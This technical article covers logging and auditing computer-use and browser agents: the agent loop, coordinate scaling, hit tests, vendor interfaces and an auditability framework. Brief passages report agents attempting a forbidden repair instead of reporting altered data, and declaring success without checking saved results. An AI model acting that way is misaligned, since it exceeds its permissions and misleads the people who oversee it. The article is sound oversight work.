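# Recording the actions of computer-use and browser agents

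## How these agents work and what a record of them is for

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a whole desktop through screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes. A browser agent operates only web pages, using the page's structure, screenshots, or both. A user gives either one a task in ordinary language, such as "book me a flu vaccination next week", and the agent works through the same forms and buttons a person would use. This lets agents use a lot of existing software without a special connection to it, but it also makes their work hard to reconstruct later. By default, an agent leaves little more than a series of clicks at positions on a screen that has since changed.

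A record of an agent's work is whatever the operator keeps so that someone who was not watching can find out what happened. It can include the model's requests, the replies to them, screenshots, video and network logs. What it should include depends on how the agent acts, which is less direct than it appears.

### The agent loop

An AI model cannot move a mouse. It produces text, and some of that text consists of structured requests for actions. A separate program, the driver, carries out the requests and returns the results to the model. (Some documentation says "executor" for the driver.)

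Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference documentation for desktop control by Claude models, describes the loop in four stages. First, the developer's program sends the model the task and a list of available actions. The model then replies with one or more requests, such as a screenshot, a left click or some text to type. The driver performs them in order, on a machine the developer controls, and sends back one result for each. Finally, the model processes the results and requests more actions or finishes with a written answer. The last two stages repeat, with no input from the user, until the model stops requesting actions or the program reaches its limit on rounds. A step is one requested action together with its result. A batch is a set of several actions that the model requests in one turn, and the driver runs the whole batch before the model sees the screen again.

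Suppose the agent has filled in the clinic's form and reached the last page, which has a "Confirm" button. The model can receive this page in more than one format. A screenshot is a grid of pixels in which the button is a coloured rectangle with a word on it. The DOM is the browser's internal tree of the page's elements. The browser also exposes an accessibility tree, a structured list of controls and text, with their roles and names, for screen readers and other assistive tools. The button might appear in that tree as the line `button "Confirm" [ref_4]`. The label in brackets is an element reference, which the driver assigns so that the model can refer to the button.

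The model can therefore specify a click by element reference, such as ref_4, or by coordinate, such as (640, 60). Anthropic's *Browser use tool* accepts both. Its coordinates are measured in pixels from the top left of the viewport, the visible part of the web page, whereas desktop coordinates are measured from the top left of the full screenshot. Element references are more reliable where the accessibility tree is good. But some content, such as a drawing canvas or a remote desktop shown inside a page, has no useful entry in the tree, so the model has to use coordinates.

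None of these views is the whole computer. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, put this in the standard notation of agent theory. At time $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which includes every running process, and the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a screenshot of the window in front. Given the user's instruction $i$, the simplest kind of agent picks its action from a probability distribution $\pi$:

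$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

A run produces a trajectory $\tau = ((o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \ldots)$, which contains what the model received and what it requested, but not the states. Whether the clinic has an appointment is a fact about the state, so even a perfect copy of the trajectory does not include it.

### Five layers of one click

The model now requests a click at (640, 60) in order to press "Confirm". A record of that click might hold five different things.

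| Layer | In the booking | Where the evidence arises |
|---|---|---|
| Action requested | Left click at (640, 60) | The model's reply |
| Input event performed | A mouse press at some point on the real display | The driver or the operating system |
| Element hit | The "Confirm" button, or perhaps the "Back" button beside it | The DOM or accessibility tree at that moment |
| Visible change | A page with the words "Appointment booked" | Screenshots from before and after |
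| Change in the underlying system | A new row in the clinic's database | The clinic's server |

A developer who logs only the request can usually guess the other four layers correctly, but the guess can be wrong when one layer doesn't match the next.

An action can go wrong between the model's request and the input event. Many drivers shrink screenshots before sending them to the model, so they have to scale the model's coordinates back up before clicking. If the scaling factor is wrong, a correct request produces a click in the wrong place. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Act Blindly* that rendering delays can also shift a click target, so that the pointer arrives where the button used to be. A recorder can catch this if it stores the position and the target separately. For each event, the desktop logger behind the *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) records the cursor position, the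 element under the cursor and the element that has keyboard focus.

An unchanged screen can mean that an action failed or that it worked without a visible effect. Network latency or a system interruption can leave the page as it was, and Zhang and colleagues argue that most agents carry on as though the action had worked. They cite a count in which timeouts from repeated, ineffective actions made up 72.3% of all failures across 1,265 task runs. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) includes a warning to the model that a correct click may change nothing on screen, as can happen when someone picks a colour before drawing.

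The last gap is the most awkward because the screen can look right while the database is wrong. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built test environments, including a mock clinic, in which the stored data changes while the agent works. In one family of tests, "Ghost Commit", the application accepts the agent's entry but stores a different value, such as an appointment the agent didn't choose. Faulty display code can also make a screenshot show a new value that the database never stored. An agent can catch an altered entry by reading the saved record again, and it did so in every run compared in the clinic version of Ghost Commit. But in all three runs where the change came at submission, it then tried a forbidden repair instead of reporting the problem. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that agents working through graphical interfaces often rely on visible feedback and declare success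 without verifying the saved result. An agent's closing message that "the appointment is booked" is therefore weak evidence about the fifth layer.

### Why a click explains less than a function call

Some agents can send an email by calling a single purpose-built function, `send_email`, with named fields for the recipient, subject and body. Someone who later finds the call in a log can tell what the agent attempted from the function's name and fields alone.

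`click(640, 60)` has no such content. Its meaning depends on what was at that point on the screen at that moment. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the model clicks at this position, types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot, and the driver returns the text "OK" for the click. The click presumably put the cursor in a search box, but a reader can infer this only from the typed words. On the clinic's page, a click at the same coordinates could confirm an appointment, and the driver would again return "OK".

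Agents often produce a readable description of an action before the executable command. Sager and colleagues describe a process called grounding, in which an agent first forms an abstract action, such as "click submit button", and then converts it into `click(x,y)`. A log that records only the command loses the description. Keeping the description helps, but it is evidence of the intended target, which may differ from what the agent clicked.

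Element references make a log clearer only if the log also holds the list that defines them. In an example from Playwright, a browser-automation tool, the reference e12 stands for a button named "Submit". Without that line from the page snapshot, a reader can't tell what e12 refers to, just as with a bare coordinate. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) point out in *Tactile* that a screenshot can also show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button, or what change would confirm that pressing it had worked.

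The log of a function call identifies the action the agent requested, which the log of a click does not do by itself. But it may not show whether the action succeeded. For example, a mail service can accept a message and then fail to deliver it.

### What people use the records for

Records of agent actions are routinely used for debugging. According to Liu and colleagues, a failed step may result from an out-of-date observation, an ambiguous target, a mistake in converting coordinates, keyboard focus in the wrong place, an application that did not respond, or a weak check afterwards. These causes look much alike from the outside. A good record can also show that the model did not cause a failure. Kadu and colleagues found 11 defects in their own testing apparatus, one of which had counted a provider's session-limit message as a failure by the model. Seven of the 11 defects affected runs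 in which the model had already been judged, and the researchers could recompute the corrected verdicts from their archive.

An audit checks whether an agent followed a rule, even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, an auditor might check whether the patient approved the booking before the agent pressed "Confirm". Anthropic advises developers to ask a human to confirm consequential actions, and to apply this check before each action in a batch, because one batch can complete a whole transaction. An auditor can verify that a human approved an action only if the record includes the approval as well as the action.

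In a dispute, the record also has to give the other side reason to believe it. If the patient insists on having asked for nine o'clock and the clinic's system shows eleven, a log that the agent's operator could have edited afterwards is not very persuasive.

Investigators of an incident start from the harm and work backwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. By then, copies of the agent's output may have passed through systems that strip out the details of how it was produced, and several companies may each hold part of the record.

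### The "Auditable Agents" framework

Nian and colleagues use this case to work out what a record must contain to support a defensible verdict. They distinguish accountability (someone can determine whether the system complied and who was responsible) from auditability (the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible). Their framework has five questions, each with two metrics. The last column below applies the questions to the clinic booking.

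| Question | Metrics | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of necessary fields present for each recorded action | Did the agent press "Confirm", and for which appointment? |
| In what context? | Share of phases observed; amount of work in the unobserved phases | Was this a first attempt, or a retry after a refusal? |
| Did it comply with policy? | Share of policies the record can decide; delay between a violation and its detection | Did the patient approve first? |
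| Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered | Did the patient, the agent or some add-on choose this clinic? |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Level on an integrity scale; time needed to verify the record | Could anyone have altered the log? |

A log of actions without their context can be misleading. In the email case, suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, and the agent reworded it and got a human's approval on the second try. A log with only the database query and the sent email would look the same as the log of a run in which nothing was blocked. Responsibility is especially hard to trace for screen-based agents. The network identity visible to a website is the driver's, as Anthropic notes. If the agent has logged in as the patient, the clinic's own logs may contain no sign that an AI model was involved.

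The first row of the table contains a distinction that matters a great deal for clicks. An action is *covered* if it appears in the record at all, and *recoverable* if enough of its fields survive to reconstruct its effect. Let $\mathcal{S}_{rel}$ be the set of relevant steps and $\widehat{F}(s)$ the set of fields about step $s$ that the record preserves. The Action Coverage Rate is the share of relevant steps with at least one surviving field:

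$$ACR = \frac{|\{s \in \mathcal{S}_{rel} : \widehat{F}(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|\mathcal{S}_{rel}|}$$

Record Fidelity takes only the covered steps, $\mathcal{S}_{cov}$, and averages the share of necessary fields, $F_{obs}(s)$, that survive for each:

$$RF = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \widehat{F}(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

If reconstructing the effect of each click requires three fields (the element hit, the appointment on display and the row saved), a log that records every click only in the form "click at (640, 60), OK" scores 1 on coverage and 0 on fidelity, because it includes every click but none of those fields. Careful researchers have this problem too. The archive of Kadu and colleagues holds only the tool's name for 1,591 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 5, and no one can now establish whether those calls were executed.

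The framework's main formal result concerns policies that a machine can check, such as "this action requires prior approval from the user". Each such policy $\pi$ (a different use of the letter from the one above) needs a set of fields $F_\pi$. If some field in $F_\pi$ is absent from every step that could bear on the policy, the answer is $\bot$, meaning that the record cannot establish whether the agent complied with the policy or violated it. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it does follow almost directly from the definition of a necessary field. In practice, it means that logging more steps does not help if they still lack the missing field. If the driver never recorded approvals, ten thousand more logged clicks will not settle whether the patient agreed. A rule against pressing "Confirm" without approval is also undecidable from coordinates alone. A stored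 screenshot might make it decidable, if someone can reliably work out which button was under the pointer.

For the last question, the paper ranks records on a four-level scale of integrity:

- Level 0, none: anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds the individual entries.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint that links it to the others, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
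- Level 3, signed: digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

Log entries have to be protected against tampering from the moment the driver writes them. An operator can sign an old log today, but the signature detects only changes made after signing.

Under the paper's definition, a run is auditable when seven of the metrics pass thresholds that the operator chooses, but the paper gives no guidance on where to set them. It also doesn't demonstrate a complete audit of any one system, and its supporting evidence comes from the researchers' own tools. One of these, a checkpoint called Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry with the tool's name, full arguments and output. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model may take seconds to respond, so delay is a weak reason to skip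 such a log. But the harmless calls in that evaluation were calls such as database queries, file reads and requests to online services, whose arguments show what was requested. A click's full arguments are just two coordinates, which don't identify what was clicked. A driver that logged clicks in the same way could reach the top integrity level with a fidelity close to zero, unless it also stored the element hit and the result of the click.

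## What counts as the argument and the result of an action

An argument is what the model passes to an action, such as a coordinate or some text to type. A result is what the driver returns to the model. Logging both for every step is the natural place to start, but how much the log contains depends on the vendor and the driver.

### The interfaces field by field

Anthropic's desktop interface for Claude has 17 actions, including clicks, drags, scrolling, typing, waiting and zooming. The browser interface has 27 actions by default and four more that a developer can switch on. Browser clicks accept either a coordinate or an element reference, but dragging requires coordinates and setting a form field's value requires a reference.

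Google's Gemini models give locations as whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a grid stretched over the screen. On a display of 1440 by 900 pixels, the grid position (450, 120) is pixel (648, 108), so a log of Gemini's clicks should also include the display size. Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, says each action also has an `intent` argument explaining the step, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." Claude may write a similar sentence, but next to the action instead of inside it, so a log of only the arguments would include Gemini's explanations but not Claude's.

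Gemini's arguments may also include a `safety_decision`. A separate safety system classifies the proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation. If the user confirms, the driver adds a `safety_acknowledgement` to the result. This records the consent alongside the action, but the field shows only that the driver set it. In Google's current sample code, the confirmation function is a placeholder that prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. If a developer left it in, the log would contain acknowledgements for actions that no user had confirmed.

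OpenAI gives a model three ways to act. The structured computer tool takes a list of mouse and keyboard actions, with positions given in screenshot pixels. The browser functions take a target element, the text to type and a tab. The model can also write a script.

| Interface | Location of an action | Other fields | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, desktop | Screenshot pixels, which some actions may omit | Held keys, scroll amount, duration | "OK" for most actions, an image for a screenshot or zoom |
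| Anthropic, browser | Viewport pixels or an element reference | Held keys, tab | Short text such as "Clicked element ref_3", plus the list of tabs if it changed |
| Google | Grid position from 0 to 999 | Intent, safety decision | Page address, any error and a screenshot |
| OpenAI, computer tool | Screenshot pixels | Mouse button, held keys | One screenshot for the whole list of actions |
| OpenAI, browser functions | Element reference | Text, tab | Text or images from the driver |
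| OpenAI, script | Whatever the script computes | None | Text and images that the script outputs |

The same action name can stand for different operations. Anthropic's `type` enters text wherever the keyboard focus is. In Google's sample driver, one `type` call clicks the field if the model gave a position, selects and deletes everything in the field, types the new text, and presses Enter if the model specified that. Suppose the clinic's form has a notes field that already reads "allergic to eggs", and the agent types "prefers mornings". The logged argument is "prefers mornings" with either driver, but a driver that only types leaves both notes in the field, while Google's sample deletes the allergy note.

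Omitted fields cause a similar problem, because defaults change between versions. Google's *Computer Use* documents an earlier interface in which the typing action pressed Enter by default. In the current interface, it does so only on request. The default scroll distance was 800 units on the grid and is now 300 pixels. A log therefore needs to include the interface version, but even that is not always enough. The earlier guide listed "yes" as the default for pressing Enter, while its sample driver treated a missing value as "no". Only a record of the keys pressed would show which default applied.

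### A batch of three actions

The batch from Anthropic's documentation, in which the model clicks, types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot, shows how little some results contain. Anthropic's sample logging function would write roughly this:

```
Action: left_click, Params: {'coordinate': [640, 60]}, Result: OK
Action: type, Params: {'text': 'pictures of cats'}, Result: OK
Action: screenshot, Params: {}, Result: [image]
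```

These lines show which actions the model requested, in what order, and that the driver detected no error, but not what was at (640, 60) or where the text went. Anthropic's sample driver returns "clicked at (640, 60)" instead of "OK", but this only repeats the argument. Neither result would reveal a mistake in scaling the coordinates. Orgo, a provider of virtual computers for agents, warns that such a mistake makes every click land short of its target and that "Nothing errors".

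That leaves the image as evidence of whether the click and the typing worked. If it shows "pictures of cats" in the search box, the typing worked. The click probably worked too, but many search pages put the cursor in the box as they load, so the text could have arrived there even if the click missed. If the box is empty, the log doesn't show whether the click missed, the text went somewhere else, or the page hadn't redrawn yet.

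The three lines also don't show that this was a batch, in which Claude chose the text without seeing what the click had done. This matters when someone asks why an agent kept typing after a click had opened the wrong window. The log can easily include this information. Anthropic gives every call an identifier that the matching result has to repeat, so keeping the identifier and a turn number lets a reader match each result to its call and see which calls were made together.

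### When an action fails partway

Under Anthropic's rule, the driver stops a batch of actions at the first failure. In an example from its browser documentation, a batch from the model consists of clicking ref_3, typing "install", and then pressing Enter. If the page has changed and ref_3 no longer exists, the driver returns an error for the click and "Not executed: an earlier action in this turn failed." for each of the other two actions. This format is good because it distinguishes the action that failed from those the driver never tried. But all three results have the same error flag, so a script that counts flags will count three failures when only one action failed.

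An error also doesn't prove that the action had no effect. Google's Python sample performs a click, waits up to five seconds for the page to load, and reports an error if loading takes longer. On a slow clinic website, a click on "Confirm" could book the appointment and still be reported as an error, and the agent might then click "Confirm" again. Similarly, according to a comment in OpenAI's desktop sample, a failed command may already have pressed a key, so the driver has to release the key anyway.

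Side effects can also be recorded in the result of the wrong action. Anthropic's browser interface doesn't allow a list of tabs in an error result. If a click opens a new tab and then fails, the tab first appears in the result of the next successful action, which didn't open it.

Some drivers, such as Google's sample, carry on with the remaining actions after an error. If a click on one field fails, the sample's next `type` call may delete the contents of whichever field has focus. OpenClaw, an agent program, lets command-line users choose whether a failure ends the batch or the other actions continue. A reader therefore has to know which rule applied before concluding anything about the actions after an error.

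Google's sample can also report success for an action it never performed. It has no code for scrolling, so a scroll request produces a warning on the developer's console and then returns the page address and a screenshot, with no error. A triple click gets the same result without the warning. A developer would have to complete the sample before using it, but a finished driver could still report success in this way for any action its developer forgot.

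OpenAI's computer tool has no separate result for each action. The model sends a list of actions under one identifier, and the driver returns one screenshot for the whole list. Each call also has a field that can read `status: "completed"`, which means only that the model has finished writing the call. The driver may not have performed any of the actions. If a run stops halfway through a list, OpenAI expects the developer's program to tell the model which actions ran. A log of only the calls and screenshots will not contain this information unless the driver adds it.

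### A screenshot after every action

An image after each action would remove much of the doubt about the search example. The image after the click would usually show whether the search box had focus, although a blinking text cursor may be invisible at that instant. The image after the typing would show where the text went. If the search then went wrong, a reader could tell which action caused the problem.

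A developer can get these images in two ways. One is to instruct the model to take them. Anthropic suggests prompting Claude to take a screenshot after each step and state in one sentence what the image shows and whether the step succeeded. The log then also contains the model's verdict on each action, which is useful when that verdict is wrong. But the agent needs more turns, and each screenshot adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens to the model's input.

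Alternatively, the driver can save an image after each action without sending it to the model. This uses no tokens and leaves the agent's behaviour almost unchanged, apart from the time each capture takes. The driver then has to mark in the log which images the model received. Otherwise, a reader might think the agent ignored a warning that it never received.

The timing of screenshots matters as much as their number. A driver that captures the screen immediately after a click may capture the old page, so Anthropic's sample code waits half a second for the interface to update. Google's sample attaches a screenshot to the result of every action in a turn, but takes only one, after the last action. A turn with three actions therefore produces three copies of the final screen, and the copy attached to the first action can be mistaken for evidence of what that action did. OpenAI's sample handlers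 skip any screenshot that the model requests in the middle of a list of actions and take a single one at the end. If the model requests "click, screenshot, type", the returned image shows the screen after the typing.

### When the argument is a script

For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends code execution over the structured computer tool. The model writes a script, and the driver runs it on the desktop or in the browser. The action has a single argument, a string called `code`. For the clinic booking, the string might contain this:

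```python
for slot in slots:
    if slot["time"] < "10:00" and is_free(slot):
        pyautogui.click(slot["x"], slot["y"])
        break
pyautogui.click(640, 60)
display(pyautogui.screenshot())
```

PyAutoGUI is a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard. A PyAutoGUI script looks for a free appointment before ten o'clock and clicks the first one it finds. It then clicks "Confirm" at (640, 60), whether or not it found an appointment.

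This code is in some ways a better argument than a list of coordinates, because the condition shows what the agent was looking for. A browser script can also refer to a button by name, which makes the intended target clear. But a reader can't tell from the code whether it clicked once or twice. The position of the first click is also missing, because `slots` and `is_free` come from an earlier script. OpenAI's setup keeps variables between calls, so the same code can do different things on different runs.

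The result contains only what the script outputs, so it doesn't fill the gap. This script returns a single screenshot because the model wrote `display` in the last line. A script that clicked twenty times and printed "done" would have only "done" as its result.

The driver therefore has to log each input event as it happens. OpenAI advises developers to enforce permissions inside the functions that a script calls, on the grounds that "a single script can perform many actions". The same functions are a convenient place for logging. A modified `click` function can write down the time, the position and the identifier of the script before it passes the click on:

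```
10:15:21.402  call 14  click (412, 388)
10:15:21.655  call 14  click (640, 60)
```

Two lines mean that the script clicked a slot before pressing "Confirm". If only the second line appears, the script found no suitable slot and pressed "Confirm" anyway.

This method can miss some of what a script does. A browser script can change a page through its DOM without any mouse or keyboard event. A desktop script may be able to import another library and avoid the modified functions, and OpenAI warns that restricting a Python script's global variables does not create a security boundary. Recording input outside the script's reach, for example in the browser or the display software, would be harder to bypass but would still miss changes made directly to the DOM. An optional action in Claude's browser interface has the same problem because it runs JavaScript with the page's full privileges. Anthropic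 leaves it off by default and tells developers who enable it to log the code.

In OpenAI's sample, the program that sends the script stops waiting after a 30-second timeout, but the script may keep running on the other machine. A log that stops at the timeout could miss later clicks, or a reader could attribute them to the next script. The log should include the time when the script actually ended, or "unknown" if the driver can't determine it.

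### Actions that depend on earlier steps

Some arguments are incomplete by design. Claude's desktop click can omit the coordinate, in which case it happens wherever the cursor is. The actions that press and release the mouse button have no arguments at all. If the agent uses them to drag an appointment across the clinic's calendar, the log shows "move, press, move, release", and a reader has to infer the start and end of the drag from the two moves. The inferred positions will be wrong if a person moved the mouse between a move and the press or release that followed it.

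A typing action doesn't specify a location either. The text goes to whatever has keyboard focus, which an earlier click, a Tab key or the page itself may have set. Pressing Tab four times moves the focus to a different element depending on where it started. In the browser, an action without a tab identifier applies to the active tab. In all these cases, the driver has the missing value or can look it up when it acts. If it records the cursor position, the focused element and the tab, nobody has to reconstruct them later.

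The key presses performed can also differ from those requested. In Anthropic's newer desktop interface, one call can request up to 100 repetitions of a key. According to its migration notes, an older driver that ignores unfamiliar fields would press the key only once. For example, the log would then contain a request for four Tabs and the result "OK", although the focus had moved by only one field.

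Scrolling changes what every later coordinate refers to. Claude's scroll action takes a number of scroll-wheel clicks, and Gemini's takes a distance in pixels. OpenAI's takes horizontal and vertical offsets, which the sample desktop driver converts into wheel clicks. How far a page moves per wheel click depends on the application and its settings, and a page already at the bottom can't scroll further down. For a web page, the driver can record the scroll position before and after the action, but on a desktop it may have only the screenshots.

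A wait is also ambiguous without its start and end times. Claude can request a wait of up to 300 seconds on a desktop and 30 in a browser. OpenAI's `wait` takes no duration, and its sample driver pauses for two seconds. The start and end times are more useful than the action's name because what the agent sees next depends on whether the page finished loading during the wait.

Claude can request an enlarged image of one region of the screen, but its next click still uses the coordinates of the full screenshot. For example, if it zooms in on the rectangle from (100, 200) to (400, 350), a click in the middle of that region is at (250, 275). Someone who marks (250, 275) on the enlarged image will usually mark the wrong spot, so the record should keep the region's coordinates with the enlarged image and link the click to a full screenshot.

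In Anthropic's browser interface, an element reference stays valid until the tab loads another page or the page's structure changes materially. Anthropic tells developers not to renumber references before the tab loads another page, because the model may still be using the old ones. Renumbering them early would also make the log ambiguous, because ref_3 could refer to "Search" at one step and "Pricing" at the next.

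### A minimal record of one step

Google advises developers to log both the actions the model suggests and those the driver carries out, along with prompts, screenshots and safety responses. The example below applies that advice to one click in the clinic booking and adds the values the model left out. The click is the first action in a batch of two, and the second is a screenshot.

| Field | Value |
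|---|---|
| Place in the run | Turn 9, action 1 of 2, call 0901 |
| Interface | Anthropic browser toolset 20260801, driver version 2.3 |
| Model's explanation | "I'll confirm the 9:00 appointment." |
| Requested action | `left_click` at viewport coordinate (640, 60) |
| Values added by the driver | Active tab (tab-1), no held keys |
| Screen before | Screenshot 31, sent to the model; page scrolled down 420 pixels |
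| Approval | Patient approved "Tuesday, 9:00" at 10:15:19 |
| Input performed | Left button pressed and released at (640, 60), 10:15:22.310 |
| Element hit | Button "Confirm" |
| Status | Executed, no error reported |
| Result returned to the model | "OK" |
| Screen after | Screenshot 32, taken at 10:15:23.415 and sent to the model; shows "Appointment booked" |
| Saved appointment | Not checked |

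The last row is there because, if the field were absent, a reader couldn't tell whether nobody had checked the clinic's database or the answer had been lost. The status needs at least four possible values: executed, failed, not executed and unknown.

For a typing action, the record holds the text and the focused field instead of the coordinate and the element hit. The text may need masking because it can be a secret, like the password that a sign-up example in Playwright's *Interaction* passes as an ordinary text argument. For a script, the driver stores the code once and writes a record like this for each input event, with the script's call identifier in the first row.

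## Making clicks and keystrokes readable

The driver can copy most fields of such a record from the model's request or from its own reply, but it has to work out which element the action hit. To turn "click at (640, 60)" into "clicked the button 'Confirm'", it converts the model's coordinates into a point on the real screen, then finds the element at that point.

### From the model's coordinates to the screen

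Drivers shrink screenshots because models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic gives the example of a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels. Earlier Claude models accept at most 1568 pixels on the long edge and about 1.15 megapixels in total. The screen meets the first limit but has about 1.48 million pixels, so the driver multiplies both sides by

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1{,}150{,}000}{1512 \times 982}} \approx 0.88$$

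and sends an image of 1330 by 864 pixels. Claude gives coordinates in the pixels of that image, and the driver divides them by the same factor. A request for (640, 60) therefore becomes a click near (727, 68).

A driver that skipped the division would click 87 pixels too far left and 8 pixels too high. The error grows with distance from the top left corner, and for a request at (1300, 800) it would be 177 pixels horizontally and 109 vertically. A log might therefore show an agent that uses a menu in the top left corner without trouble but misses targets farther away.

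The same request can refer to different points in different runs. Newer Claude models accept images of up to about 3.75 megapixels, so the driver can send this screen at full size and use (640, 60) without conversion. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) suggests 1280 by 720 as a simple default for the earlier models. Because 1280 by 720 is proportionally wider than the screen, the driver has to scale width and height by different factors, and (640, 60) becomes (756, 81).

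On a Mac with a Retina display, a screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system the mouse uses. A screen of 1512 by 982 produces an image of 3024 by 1964. If the driver sent that image to the model unchanged, it would have to halve the coordinates the model returned. Gemini's grid from 0 to 999 doesn't depend on the image size, but it is coarser than the pixels of a large display. Google's sample driver divides the horizontal grid position by 1000, multiplies it by the screen width and drops the fraction, so one step on the grid is about 1.5 pixels on the 1512-pixel screen and almost 4 on a display 3840 pixels wide.

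One formula covers all these cases:

$$x_{click} = x_0 + x_{model} \times \frac{W_{area}}{W_{model}}$$

Here $W_{model}$ is the width of the image the model received, or 1000 for Gemini's grid. $W_{area}$ is the width of the screen area shown in that image, in the units the driver uses for clicks, and $x_0$ is the left edge of that area. The vertical coordinate works the same way. A reader needs these values, the display density and the type of coordinates to redo the conversion. The driver should also log the final point so that the reader can detect a mistake in the conversion.

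Anthropic recommends drawing the requested clicks on the screenshots when investigating failures. Each mark has to use the coordinate system of the image it is drawn on, so the requested coordinates belong on the image the model received and the final point belongs on the full-size screenshot. Misses that all go in one direction suggest a scaling error, while near misses often involve small targets. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 display shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is scaled down to 1280 by 720.

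### Finding the element under the point

A hit test finds which interface element lies under a given coordinate at a given moment. It has four steps:

1. Take all the elements whose bounds contain the point.
2. Remove those that are invisible or that lie under another element.
3. Choose the most specific one left, preferring a control such as a button to the plain text inside it.
4. Store its role, name and bounds, the page address, and a value for how confident the match is.

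Suppose the clinic's page contains these elements, with bounds in viewport pixels:

| Element | Left, top, width, height | Contains (640, 60)? |
|---|---|---|
| Page "Book an appointment" | 0, 0, 1280, 720 | Yes |
| Form "Your appointment" | 240, 20, 800, 400 | Yes |
| Button "Back" | 470, 44, 100, 32 | No |
| Button "Confirm" | 590, 44, 100, 32 | Yes |
| Text "Confirm" | 612, 52, 56, 16 | Yes |

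Four elements contain the point. The text is the smallest, but it is only the button's label. Controls take priority, so the button is selected.

Browsers have a function, `elementFromPoint`, that returns the topmost element at a viewport coordinate. If the point is inside an embedded frame, the function returns the frame, and the driver has to call the function again inside it. The driver should call the function immediately before the click, because the click may remove the element.

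A reader can also run a hit test later if the log includes each element's bounds. Playwright's *Snapshots* describes an option that adds these bounding boxes to the text version of the page. They take little space, but they don't show which element was on top. If a cookie notice covered "Confirm", both elements' boxes would contain the clicked point.

### How existing recorders name the target

*Work2Skill* (2026) records people performing computer tasks so that an AI model can turn the recordings into instructions for agents. Its recorder also has to name the target of each click. One method searches saved copies of the accessibility tree for elements whose bounds contain the click, then ranks them by confidence and by whether a user can operate them, with a penalty for large areas.

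Saved trees can be incomplete or out of date. On Linux, the collector takes one every two seconds by default, with at most six levels and 400 elements. For each click or drag, *Work2Skill* therefore also queries the accessibility system at the pointer's position. It prefers elements in the active window, then named controls, then other named elements, then deeper elements, and finally smaller ones. It records whether the query identified the target fully, only coarsely or not at all, or ended in an error or a timeout. These labels are easier to interpret than a confidence score of 0.8, which would mean little unless someone had checked how often matches with that score were correct.

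When the recorder exports a session, it matches the query results to the actions by time and type. If that fails, it can use the nearest action within 2.5 seconds. If a click still has no target, the recorder can take one from the nearest specific accessibility event within 3 seconds, such as a change of selection. *Work2Skill* describes these windows as tolerances in the software, "not measured accuracy bounds". They are wide even for the human demonstrators, who performed an action every 2.3 to 3.7 seconds on average, so a 3-second window can easily include a neighbouring action. They would be far too wide for a script, which can click twice in a quarter of a second. The recorder does keep the source and time offset of each target it fills in this way, so a reader can discard the doubtful ones.

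The Windows recorder behind the *A11y-CUA Dataset* depends less on matching events afterwards, because it stores the element under the cursor with each mouse press and release. It also stores the element's bounds, the window's title, position and state, and the name of the program. For a drag, it stores the elements at both ends, the distance and the duration. It saves a full accessibility tree only when the focus moves to another window or when the tree has changed after a 15-second pause.

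The operating system's interfaces exposed only the browser's outer parts, such as the tabs and address bar, so the recorder also uses a Chrome extension to report events inside each page and details of the elements involved. An operator whose agent uses a browser on a full desktop may need a similar combination of operating-system and in-page recording.

In Tactile, the tool layer by Liu and colleagues, the agent chooses a named target before it acts. Tactile gives the agent a ranked list of candidates from the accessibility tree, text recognition and the screen image. If the chosen target supports a built-in "press" operation, Tactile can trigger it without moving the mouse. The trace stores the candidates, the choice, the method of acting, the coordinate system and the evidence that the action worked. A reader can tell from this whether the correct target was missing from the list, ranked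 too low, or available but not chosen.

Building such a list takes time. In one recorded Zoom session, the tree grew to 468 elements and took 0.24 to 0.85 seconds to read. Querying a single point examines much less of the interface, so the screen has less time to change before the click.

### Keystrokes need a focused field and a state

For typing, the driver looks up the element with keyboard focus instead of running a hit test. The record needs to identify the field because text such as "prefers mornings" makes sense in the clinic's notes field but is a mistake in the date-of-birth field. Focus can move during typing, as on forms that split a date into three boxes and jump to the next box when one is full. The driver should therefore record the focused element and its contents before and after the typing. Recording the contents also shows whether the page shortened, reformatted or autocompleted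 the text.

The *Work2Skill* recorder doesn't run its Linux query for a target on keyboard input, and by default it summarises ordinary typing instead of storing each key. This collects less personal text, but a reader may have to check the video to see where the text was typed.

Recording the focused element is even more important when an agent navigates by keyboard, which Anthropic recommends for some targets that are too small to click reliably. In the *A11y-CUA Dataset*, blind and low-vision participants averaged 179 key presses per task and used no mouse actions. Arrow keys and Tab made up 72% of their keystrokes, so without the focused element, most of such a log would consist of lines like "Tab, Tab, Down".

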